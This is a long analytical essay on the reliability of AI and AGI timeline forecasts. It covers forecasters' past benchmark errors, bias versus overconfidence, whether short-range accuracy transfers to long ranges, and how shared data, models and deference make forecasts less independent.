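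A reader's comment on the institute's post makes the miss look smaller. The test set had only 15 hard problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The highest score among several models would reach five by luck more often. The benchmark's problems also change over time, though a harder set can't lower the final result, because the question is about the best score.

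In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, superforecasters said 3.5 and the public said 3. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

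The experts' median forecast implies that the horizon would double about 1.2 times in just over eight months, or once every seven months, which was the average pace from 2019 to 2025. If it had doubled every 131 days, the faster rate measured since 2023, it would have reached nearly six hours by December. The median expert seems to have given little weight to the recent acceleration.

This forecast isn't wrong yet, since 3.4 hours is still above the May result. The final value may also depend more on METR's tests than on AI progress. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR warns that it may measure new models late or skip them. If nobody measures the best model of December 2026, the experts' forecast could turn out to be right because of the missing measurement rather than because they judged AI progress correctly.

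LEAP should eventually provide a better record than these two questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey, so the institute can score the same people repeatedly.

### Bias and overconfidence

A biased forecaster is wrong in a consistent direction. Bias lowers coverage just as overconfidence does, so you can't distinguish the two from coverage alone. The next table shows forecasters who give 80% intervals, assuming forecasts and errors both follow bell curves.

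| Forecaster | Coverage | True value above the interval | True value below the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Biased: right width, but centred one standard deviation too low | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Overconfident: right centre, but only two thirds of the right width | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The biased forecaster should raise her estimates without changing the width of her intervals, while the overconfident forecaster should make her intervals 50% wider around the same estimates.

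Clara's 80% intervals contained 12 of 20 unrelated values. If four of the eight values she missed were above her intervals and four were below, she is probably overconfident. If all eight were above, she is almost certainly biased, because eight misses that were equally likely to fall on either side would all fall on the same side less than 1% of the time.

The errors in the 2021 and 2022 benchmark forecasts suggest bias, since the tournament's participants and most of Steinhardt's forecasters erred in the same direction. Those in the Metaculus tournament suggest overconfidence more than bias, because they went both ways and many of the over-optimistic ones were large.

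In the AI Digest survey, participants' intervals contained the true value least often for revenue, where the median forecast was about half the true value. Most of the intervals that missed must therefore have been too low. But participants overestimated public concern about AI, so raising all their forecasts of AI's effects would have made that forecast less accurate.

The direction of the error also depends on who is forecasting. The AI Digest participants, who expected HLMI soon, forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, as did *AI 2027*. The LEAP experts, who expected HLMI much later, forecast too low a score on LiveCodeBench Pro. Telling every forecaster to expect faster benchmark progress would have helped the LEAP experts more than the other two.

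### How many separate surprises there were

The joint probability that forecasters implied for the tournament's four AI outcomes depends heavily on whether the outcomes were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500. If all four had a single cause, the joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts.

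The forecasters' errors seem largely to share a common cause. Better language models raised scores on mathematics, exam questions and reading, and both MATH and the Olympiad consist of competition problems. The forecasters badly underestimated that improvement, but their errors on these tests may amount to a single mistake.

The records also overlap. MATH appears in Steinhardt's contests and in the tournament. Metaculus's analysis of its own record includes questions from the tournament that Prieto studied. The AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* both cover SWE-bench Verified and company revenue in 2025.

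All these figures may reflect only about four large surprises in which progress was faster than forecast: the rise in language models' scores after 2021, the arrival of reasoning models such as o3, the growth of revenue in 2025, and the progress in programming from late 2025 onwards. If surprises were equally likely to be fast or slow, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for a lasting bias, because the list leaves out results that were slower than forecast, such as the 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified.

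## Whether a short-range record carries over to AGI dates

A good record on short-range questions is only weak evidence about who is right on AGI dates. Some people do forecast better than others, but nobody has shown that those who predict next year's AI progress well also date AGI well. The case for trusting them anyway goes like this:

1. Some people forecast measurably better than others over months or a few years.
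2. Their skill is general, so it also works in other subjects and at longer ranges.
3. Dating AGI takes the same skill.
4. The AGI dates of people with the best short-range records therefore deserve the most weight.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies a version of this argument to biological catastrophes. Its author prefers superforecasters' estimates for the coming century to those of domain experts, partly because of the two groups' track records, but he calls the evidence on those records scant. One comparison covered forecasts of the effects of development programmes a few years ahead, which he admits is very different from forecasting catastrophic risk over a century.

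The safest premise is that forecasting skill exists. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that pooled forecasts had an error score of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for ordinary forecasters. But superforecasters earn the title through their results and make up about 1.5% of a group of volunteers, so luck probably helped some of them qualify. Grace and colleagues know of no unusual forecasting skill among the AI researchers they surveyed, so the argument from a short-range record doesn't support the survey's 2047 date for HLMI. It might support the superforecasters' median for AGI, which is also 2047.

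### Accuracy and long-range views

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, warns that superforecasters' ability in one domain may not transfer to others. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people made both short-range and long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute correlated their scores on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

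If skill carried over strongly, the more accurate participants should have leaned towards whichever view of the risks is correct, but they didn't lean either way. That counts against the argument, though the test could easily have missed a modest link. With 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 isn't significant, and 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If half of the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14.

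The correct risk estimate might also be a moderate one. Skilled forecasters would then cluster around it, and the correlation between skill and estimated risk would be zero even though skill improved accuracy. Risk also differs from timing, since a forecaster can expect AGI by 2035 and think it will be safe.

The tournament shows that a short-range record can't settle the dispute between its two main groups, the specialists and the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations in accuracy, yet the specialists were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion moved neither side much.

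### Same benchmarks, different dates

The AI Digest survey about 2025 is much more directly relevant to AGI dates. Epoch AI split the participants by when they expected HLMI and compared their scores (higher is better) on the survey's benchmark questions.

| Expected date of HLMI | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so these differences are tiny by comparison. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap in the means at least this large 39% of the time.

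Ninety per cent of these participants expected HLMI by 2040, so the comparison is mostly between people who expected it in the 2020s and people who expected it in the 2030s. It provides little evidence about people who, like the typical LEAP expert, expect AGI around 2050.

Even a survey with more sceptics might not have settled the question. Suppose Diana and Emil both expect AI to reach the top of today's benchmarks in 2028. Diana thinks developers will then need three more years to build AI that can replace office workers, so she says 2031. Emil says 2045 because he thinks they will need 17 years, since real jobs are full of vague goals, long projects and missing information that benchmarks leave out. Their forecasts of next year's benchmark scores will be identical every year until 2028, so they will earn identical marks for accuracy, and those marks will not test their disagreement about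 what happens after 2028.

Lifland and Erdil disagree in much this way. Many survey participants didn't separate benchmark progress from HLMI dates so cleanly, since those who expected HLMI by 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But fast benchmark progress can't refute the late dates of people who accept that it will happen.

Evidence about AI's use in real work would test Emil's view more directly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but become useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with fast-growing revenue as a possible exception. Revenue is an imperfect test too, because companies can spend heavily on AI that helps their staff but can't replace them.

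### Accuracy at longer ranges

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that most questions in the Good Judgment Project ran for one to six months. The superforecasters' median date for AGI is about 21 years away, at least 40 times as far.

The best evidence on long-range forecasts comes from geopolitics. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers after the 25 years had passed, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

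Tetlock and colleagues found that error grew with the length of the forecast, 2.5 times as fast for questions about borders as for questions about nuclear weapons. At the rates they estimated, lengthening a forecast from 5 to 25 years adds about 0.04 to the Brier score on nuclear questions and 0.10 on border questions.

Some of that growth in error would occur without any loss of skill, because rare events are more likely to happen over longer periods, which makes them harder to score well on. One of the 42 nuclear forecasts came true within 5 years, and five did within 25. Someone who knew these frequencies but nothing about individual countries would have had a Brier score of 0.02 at 5 years and 0.10 at 25. The actual forecasters' error rose by only about half as much.

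Another measure is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock and his co-authors, puts this at 97% for specialists and 89% for generalists on the 25-year nuclear questions. The specialists' advantage grew as forecasts got longer. On questions about borders, where specialists had no advantage to begin with, accuracy fell faster.

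These results support the argument more than the poor reputation of long-range forecasting would suggest, because where knowledge helped over five years, it still helped over 25. But the study had only 47 participants, 15 of them nuclear specialists, and every nuclear forecast that came true concerned India, Pakistan or North Korea. Participants could also score well by knowing which countries were closer to a bomb, such as Pakistan rather than Nigeria, without much idea of the year. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is entirely about the year.

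Studies of technology forecasts are closer to the subject but harder to interpret. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites a 2013 study in which 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more did. In another exercise the paper describes, 13 of 18 long-range predictions were right. These success rates depend heavily on how bold the predictions were. Muehlhauser adds that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge and rarely come with probabilities. He also isn't convinced by the 2013 study's model of how well random guessing would have done.

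For forecasts about AI, the evidence covers only about two years ahead. Prieto's 2023 analysis of the Metaculus tournament, also published by Open Philanthropy (2023), found no change in accuracy between questions that closed less than a year before they resolved and those that closed about two years before. His 95% interval for the change in score is −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. The unit is almost certainly a day, because the scores vary so much between questions. If so, the interval allows a fall of 0.73 over a year. The crowd's average score was 0.70, where zero means no better than spreading the probability evenly, so the analysis can't rule out that one extra year eliminated the crowd's entire advantage.

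### The database of 95 predictions

Old predictions of AGI itself might seem to offer a more direct test. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered from literature dating back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

Armstrong turned each prediction into a single date. He took the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance, or the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

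Armstrong and Sotala tested two jokes about the field. The data didn't support the first, that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Of 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death. The data gave more support to the second, that AI is always about 20 years away. Of the predictions tested, 21 of 62 by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts fell 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing.

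But Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for expertise. The 62 "experts" were apparently the entries labelled "expert authority", which described how someone had reached a prediction. An AI researcher who argued from a model of hardware progress therefore counted as a non-expert, and several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

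Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He calls the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups now differ. That doesn't show that experts know more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make it their career. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this kind of selection could shift a group's median forecast by around two decades.

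AI Impacts also objects to how the predictions were collected, because people with a striking date have more reason to announce it. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds that surveys of similar people give medians roughly a decade later than public statements do. The original list counted some entire surveys as single predictions and included duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI and some data collected in a biased way. After AI Impacts removed these and added a few missing predictions, the list had 65 entries, and the median date on Armstrong's measure was still 2030.

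The clustering around 20 years is weak evidence of bias. For example, a forecaster who assumes that AGI, if it hasn't yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year will always predict the same wait. The resemblance to failed predictions also proves little. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so failed predictions tend to have shorter waits.

Sotala (2016) accepts Grace's correction but maintains that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. He points out that their predictions contradict one another, that many have already failed, and that psychologists would expect expertise to develop poorly in this field. These are good reasons for wide intervals, but they don't help in choosing between forecasters. The database doesn't help either, because it has no short-range scores for the people in it.

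### Whether AGI dates take the same skill

The psychological research that Sotala mentions is relevant to the claim that dating AGI takes the same skill as making shorter-range forecasts. It finds that people become good judges when they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Forecasts of next year's benchmark results roughly meet these conditions, but forecasts of AGI dates don't. Forecasters can partly make up for this by splitting the problem into parts and testing some of them early, as Armstrong and Sotala recommend.

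How much a short-range forecasting record helps depends on what AGI still requires. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress through work and money, from insight. People can estimate grind quite well because they have seen many similar projects, but they can't estimate insight well. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Someone who has predicted several years of AI progress has practised most of the task if AGI needs only more computing power and engineering, but practice at extending trends helps much less if AGI needs a new idea.

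### How far one-sided surprises should move a reader

Bias in short-range forecasts might carry over to AGI dates even if accuracy doesn't. Someone who keeps underestimating benchmark progress may also underestimate the pace of AI progress in general, and that probably influences her AGI date.

Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% chance that a group's AGI dates are too late. She thinks surprises about AI progress are equally likely to be fast or slow if the dates aren't too late, and more likely to be fast if they are. Each fast surprise then multiplies her odds that the dates are too late by the 'too late' case's probability of a fast surprise, divided by 50%. The table shows the result for the four large fast surprises since 2021, and for only two, in case some of the four share a cause.

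| Chance that a surprise is fast if the dates are too late | Probability of late bias after two surprises | After four |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 67% |
| 70% | 66% | 79% |
| 90% | 76% | 91% |

The top row suits readers who agree with Emil that benchmarks are weak evidence about AI replacing workers. The bottom row assumes the two are very closely linked, and I don't expect many forecasters to accept that assumption.

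With the 70% figure, one slow surprise multiplies the odds by 0.6, which more than cancels a fast surprise. Two fast surprises and one slow one would leave the reader at 54%, almost where she started.

Even a large change in these probabilities moves her date by only a few years. Suppose her median would be 2047 if the superforecasters are unbiased and 2040 if their dates are too late. Weighting the two equally puts her central date in mid-2043. Raising the probability that their dates are too late to 66% moves it to mid-2042, about a year earlier, and raising it to 91% moves it by less than three years. She would have to believe the bias was much larger for the record to move her date from the 2040s to 2030.

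The superforecasters gave their 2047 median in spring 2026, when they already knew how badly people had underestimated AI in 2022, and they may have corrected for it. Only errors they haven't yet corrected for justify moving their date further, because adjusting for the others would count the same evidence twice.

A better test will come in 2030, the deadline for a tournament question on whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which would be almost no evidence about which group to trust on later dates.

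## Which data, models and people the forecasts share

Agreement among forecasters on an AGI date is strong evidence only if they reached it independently, and many did not. Several well-known forecasts from 2021 to 2023 relied on Cotra's compute framework, and most of the model-based forecasts from 2025 and 2026 rely on work by METR. Forecasters also read each other's work and adjust their dates towards those of people they respect.

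### What each forecast draws on

The table lists links that forecasters or reviewers have documented. Most of the older links come from Epoch AI's collection of forecasts and from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a report on the 2022 forecasting tournament (XPT). The entry for Ord comes from his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. A dash means no link is documented, though the forecaster may still have used such an input.

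| Forecast | Measurements | Models | Other people's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | – | Several of the models in Epoch AI's collection | – |
| Cotra, 2022 | – | Her own 2020 compute framework | – |
| XPT teams, 2022 | – | Cotra's framework | Karnofsky's |
| Davidson's takeoff model, 2023 | – | Cotra's framework | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute's calculation, 2023 | – | Cotra's framework | XPT superforecasters' answers |
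| Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025 | METR's time horizon and RE-Bench | – | Inputs from three FutureSearch forecasters |
| AI Futures Project, August and November 2026 | METR's time horizon and its estimate of Anthropic's pace | One model shared by the members | – |
| METR's simpler model, 2026 | – | The AI Futures model, cut from 33 inputs to eight | – |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and METR's survey of technical workers | – | – |
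| Ord, 2026 | – | – | Kokotajlo's and others' |

Errors in METR's measurements would change more of the current forecasts than errors in any other input. Three of the five forecasts from 2025 and 2026 use METR's data directly. Ord draws on Kokotajlo's dates, which depend on the same data, and METR's own simpler model started from the AI Futures model.

The error METR corrected in March 2026 is a small example of such a fault, since everyone who extrapolated the January figures started from the same inflated values. The fault would be much larger if Naam is right that the time horizon overstates what AI does in real work. The AI Futures Project would be less affected because it no longer relies on the time horizon alone, but the largest single influence on its November forecast was another METR figure, the estimate of Anthropic's pace.

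Epoch AI also supplies both data and forecasts. It tracks training compute and has built two timeline models, as Sarma and colleagues note. If another forecaster extrapolated Epoch AI's compute data and arrived at Epoch AI's date, the match would mainly be evidence that both had calculated correctly, since they would have used the same data.

The table omits the AI Impacts survey, the Metaculus crowd and the LEAP panel because each combines the judgements of hundreds of people, and nobody can trace what each person relied on. LEAP's panelists forecast METR's time horizon in the same survey as AGI, so they at least knew of that measure when they gave their dates.

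### Forecasts built on Cotra's framework

Cotra's 2020 framework compares the compute that transformative AI would need with the compute developers could afford, and its median arrival date is 2052. In 2022 her median was 2040, but Epoch AI points out that she derived it from the same model. Davidson extended the approach in 2023 to build his takeoff model. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either model.

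In the same year the Forecasting Research Institute used the framework to interpret its tournament. It replaced some of Cotra's inputs with superforecasters' answers to corresponding questions but kept her distribution of required compute. The resulting median was about 2080. The next table compares the results with Cotra's and with the superforecasters' answers to a separate question, whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists.

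| By | Cotra's framework, her inputs | Cotra's framework, some inputs from superforecasters | Superforecasters on Bostrom affirming AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% | 20.5% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% | 74.8% |

The model and the direct forecast in the last two columns nearly agree for 2050, but they share two sources, so neither independently confirms the other. The same group of superforecasters supplied both columns, and XPT teams cited Cotra's report when they argued for shorter timelines. A forecaster who found that report persuasive would tend to give answers about Bostrom that resembled its results.

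The institute warns against treating the calculation as the participants' view. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.8% chance of transformative AI, while the framework with their inputs gave about 35%. Definitions explain some of that gap, since the survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, whereas the framework estimates only whether enough compute is within reach. The 2080 date for transformative AI is not the superforecasters' own forecast, because it also depends on Cotra's compute requirements, which they did not supply.

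An error in those requirements would affect everyone who uses them. Suppose transformative AI needs only a hundredth of the compute that Cotra assumed. A forecaster who expects affordable compute to triple every year would then be about four years too late, and one who expects it to double every two years about 13 years too late. The gap between their dates might look like healthy disagreement, even though both forecasts contain the same error. Comparing them could reveal a mistake about compute growth, on which they differ, but not the mistake about requirements.

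Some people think Cotra's requirements contain an error of this kind. In the comments on the forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, one person argued that her method would have overestimated, by orders of magnitude, the compute needed to match animal vision or the language areas of the brain. Another agreed that the requirements were far too high but considered the framework the best publicly available model.

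Readers who combine forecasts can easily count Cotra's biological anchors framework more than once. When Epoch AI's staff weighted the forecasts in their collection by trustworthiness, the biological anchors model received half of the weight among models, and Cotra and Karnofsky together received 29% of the weight among judgement-based forecasts. The weighted medians were 2089 for models and 2045 for judgement. In the comments on Sevilla's *Literature review of TAI timelines* (2023), the forum post that announced the collection, one reader averaged the medians to get 2067 and asked how much weight each type deserved. Another wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were. Any average of the two medians counts Cotra's framework once among the models, again through Cotra's own judgement, and probably a third time through Karnofsky's.

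### Whom forecasters defer to

People also adopt dates from each other without using anyone's model. According to the post on reporting timelines, people may treat everyone's dates as independent impressions, when all knowledge about timelines might come from, say, the same ten people. If so, hearing the same date from many colleagues would make people too sure of it. The post offers no data to support this.

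*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an opt-in survey from October 2022, in which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. Respondents most often named Cotra and themselves, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Karnofsky and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky formed a middle group.

Clarke then grouped people whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments, putting Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report in a single group named after Open Philanthropy. Someone who deferred to Cotra first, Karnofsky second and Christiano third would therefore have learned little more than Cotra alone could have told them.

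The survey probably understates deference. Clarke suspects that some of the people named less often defer to the better-known ones. A commenter added that respondents may not like to admit, even to themselves, that they have no view of their own. The respondents were volunteers from two forums, so the results don't describe AI researchers or superforecasters. The ranking is also four years old, and Cotra has since written that she defers heavily on timelines to people such as the engineers at METR and Redwood Research, because they have more hands-on experience with AI. People who still defer to her may be relying on METR without realising it.

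### Echo chambers and cascades

One reader of the same collection, which was posted on LessWrong under the name Epoch, complained of a "severe echo chamber effect within most of the forecasts". The reader said that Karnofsky and Cotra influence each other through conversation, and that Metaculus and the Samotsvety forecasters already incorporate the biological anchors framework. Only some of these claims are documented. Epoch AI confirms that Karnofsky drew on several of the collected models. It also reports that Samotsvety's dates moved earlier largely because its members switched from models based on historical base rates to models of how AI develops, but it doesn't name the models they switched to. Nobody has shown how much the Metaculus crowd relied on Cotra's work.

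The reader's solution was to give much more weight to base-rate methods such as Davidson's semi-informative priors, which give much later dates. These methods avoid the shared assumptions about compute requirements, but that independence doesn't by itself make them accurate, and they leave out almost everything people have learned about how AI works.

An information cascade, a more specific mechanism than an echo chamber, occurs when forecasters give earlier forecasts so much weight that their own evidence hardly affects what they publish. Suppose Farah, Georg and Hana have equally good evidence, and Farah publishes first. Georg gives three quarters of the weight to her date and a quarter to his own evidence. Hana then gives three quarters to the average of the two published dates and a quarter to her own evidence.

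| Forecaster | Date suggested by own evidence | Published date |
|---|---|---|
| Farah | 2032 | 2032 |
| Georg | 2044 | 2035 |
| Hana | 2050 | About 2038 |
| Average | 2042 | About 2035 |

The three published dates lie within six years of each other, although the evidence supports dates 18 years apart. Their average is seven years earlier than the evidence supports, because Farah's evidence accounts for about 80% of it. If Hana had published first, the average would have been too late. Learning from other people is sensible, but a fourth person who counts the three published dates as three separate pieces of evidence will be misled.

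Publishing the dates in the middle column would prevent this. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* does roughly that, giving full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter keeps these figures close to what they would believe without deferring to others, "to avoid deference cascades". Deferring would make the distribution a little wider, with a later median but a higher probability of very short timelines. The commenter admits that even the view without deference is not fully independent, because it grew out of conversations with many people.

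Ord argues for a broad distribution because experts disagree and the evidence can't settle the question. That is a good reason for a planner to be unsure, but it means his forecast partly summarises other people's, so it adds less to theirs than an independent forecast would.

Over the tournament's four months, the standard deviation of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, and the spread of their answers to the question about Bostrom fell by 42%. They exchanged arguments in teams, so they may have corrected each other's mistakes. However, reciprocal scoring rewarded them for predicting each other's answers, which gave them a reason to converge even if they learned nothing. Among the AI specialists, the spread grew on both questions, but no more than nine of them answered either one.

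### Language models that err together

Forecasters can now also consult several language models, but the models' opinions may not be independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are older models from three different companies. Each model gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro calculated each error as the probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), then measured how strongly the errors of each pair of models were correlated.

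| Pair | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 |

The average correlation between the models' errors is 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. All three models gave too much probability to "yes". Some of the models may have seen the answers in their training data, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 27% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. The average hardly changed, at 0.78.

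Spiro concludes that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise". That is probably too strong, because the measure also picks up bad luck. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who gave it a low probability has a large error, including people who reasoned separately and well. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. If nobody could have improved on that score, this unavoidable error alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between models whose mistakes were otherwise unrelated. Mistakes the models share would account for the rest of the correlation. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from other research and may not be comparable.

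Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people. On 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers over the following months. They also moved towards the truth, as expected when news arrives. After Spiro allowed for this, the remaining shift towards the models was not statistically significant, at 0.023, or about a quarter of a percentage point for every ten points between the crowd and the models.

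This result doesn't rule out an influence. Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The second reading of the crowd's forecast dates from February 2023, when people had had little time to change their habits, and it was compared with answers from later models than forecasters could use at the time. Metaculus users are also more skilled than most people who ask a chatbot about the future, and their combined forecast was far more accurate than any of the three models.

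Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models tended to err. The two patterns were similar before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87) but not afterwards (−0.28). Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training data instead of giving people new ones. With only five subject categories, neither correlation is statistically significant, so the inference is at most an interesting hypothesis.

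### RAND's claim of independent methods

Sarma and colleagues call expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models "multiple independent forecasting approaches". They argue that the signal is stronger because these approaches have all moved towards earlier dates, an argument that depends on the approaches being independent. They add that all the methods have significant limitations.

According to the original sources, the AI Impacts survey's date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved about 25 years earlier between the start of 2020 and mid-2023, and Cotra's median moved about ten years earlier between 2020 and 2022.

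The timing suggests that the methods are at least partly independent. The surveyed researchers' forecast hardly changed between 2016, when they gave 2061, and 2022, when they gave 2060, but by then Cotra had moved hers by a decade. If all three methods had followed one source, their forecasts would have moved together. But Cotra and the Metaculus crowd may well have influenced each other, as their medians for their respective targets were only a year apart in 2022. The researchers' date moved only after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which every Metaculus user and modeller had also seen.

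All three methods start from people's beliefs, though they turn those beliefs into a date in different ways. If those people all overestimate what a new chatbot implies about AGI, all three will produce dates that are too early.

Other passages of the RAND review undercut its claim. The review says that current forecasting relies on "a narrow set of methods and disciplinary perspectives" and recommends bringing in outsiders who could challenge shared assumptions. It also warns that the companies with the largest investments in AI often announce the earliest dates, so corporate forecasts and spending reinforce each other without either confirming the other. Yet it cites an "independent European policy assessment", which found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, as part of a notable convergence. It describes that assessment as a review of the same evidence, and the review's reference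 list gives RAND as the assessment's publisher. The review also thanks Cotra and Kokotajlo, among others, for feedback, which probably improved the text but also ties the review to two of the forecasters it covers.

GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of the review's text, which creates a further dependence because these models come from the same three companies as the ones in Spiro's study. The researchers checked the drafts, found invented citations and confused concepts, and say they watched for blind spots the models might share. The review still confuses two definitions of HLMI. When it compares the survey's two questions, it describes HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is the wording of an older survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. The AI Impacts definition covers every task, which is a much higher bar. Anyone who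 copies the definition from the review will repeat the mistake, whether a model or a person made it.

RAND's claim is therefore too strong. The shift across methods is good evidence that many informed people found recent AI progress faster than they had expected. It is much weaker evidence that AGI will come early, because they were all interpreting mostly the same progress.

### Common evidence and common error

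Forecasters can reasonably reply that they share data because the data are the best available. Ignoring METR's time horizon to keep a forecast independent would probably make the forecast worse. Deferring to Cotra in 2022 could also have been sensible, since few people had studied the question as thoroughly.

Whether sharing does harm depends on what forecasters share. Suppose three doctors look at one X-ray and all see a broken wrist. If the image is sound, they agree because the wrist is broken, and they are right to rely on it. Their agreement also makes it unlikely that any of them misread it. But if the hospital has mixed up two patients' images, all three are wrong, and a second X-ray would reveal the mistake while a fourth doctor looking at the same image would not notice it.

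Several forecasters extrapolate from the same data, METR's time horizon. If they don't also share code, their agreement helps rule out mistakes in the extrapolation, such as the coding error behind *AI 2027*. But it can't show that METR's tasks resemble the work of an AI company. Checking that requires evidence from another source, such as records of how long AI works unaided in real jobs. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google are evidence of this type, and they suggest slower progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a weaker check because it is also built from benchmarks and could have the same faults as METR's tasks.

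Forecasters could also show how much their forecasts depend on a shared input by publishing a second date calculated without it. The AI Futures Project is well placed to do this because it already combines three methods to forecast the automated coder. If its date barely changed without METR's time horizon, a fault in that measure would have little effect on the project's own forecast. If the date changed by several years, readers would know that the project's forecast and others based on the time horizon could all be wrong for the same reason.

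## How shared errors change the confidence a set of forecasts deserves

Eight forecasts of when AGI will arrive may deserve little more confidence than one. Averaging the dates cancels the mistakes that differ from person to person, but it leaves the mistakes that come from shared data, models and assumptions. Nobody can measure these shared mistakes before AGI arrives. The same two forecasts can also produce a combined date with a standard deviation of under three years or almost nine, depending on the rule used to combine them.

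### Averaging correlated errors

Suppose n forecasters each name a date. Each date has an error, and the errors average zero over many questions, with variance s². The errors of any two forecasters have correlation c, so their covariance is cs². The error of the average date is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Its variance contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

(1/n²) × [ns² + n(n − 1)cs²] = s²(c + (1 − c)/n).

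As n grows, (1 − c)/n shrinks towards zero, but c stays where it is.

The average of m independent forecasts would have variance s²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of forecasts,

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)c),

which never exceeds 1/c when c is positive.

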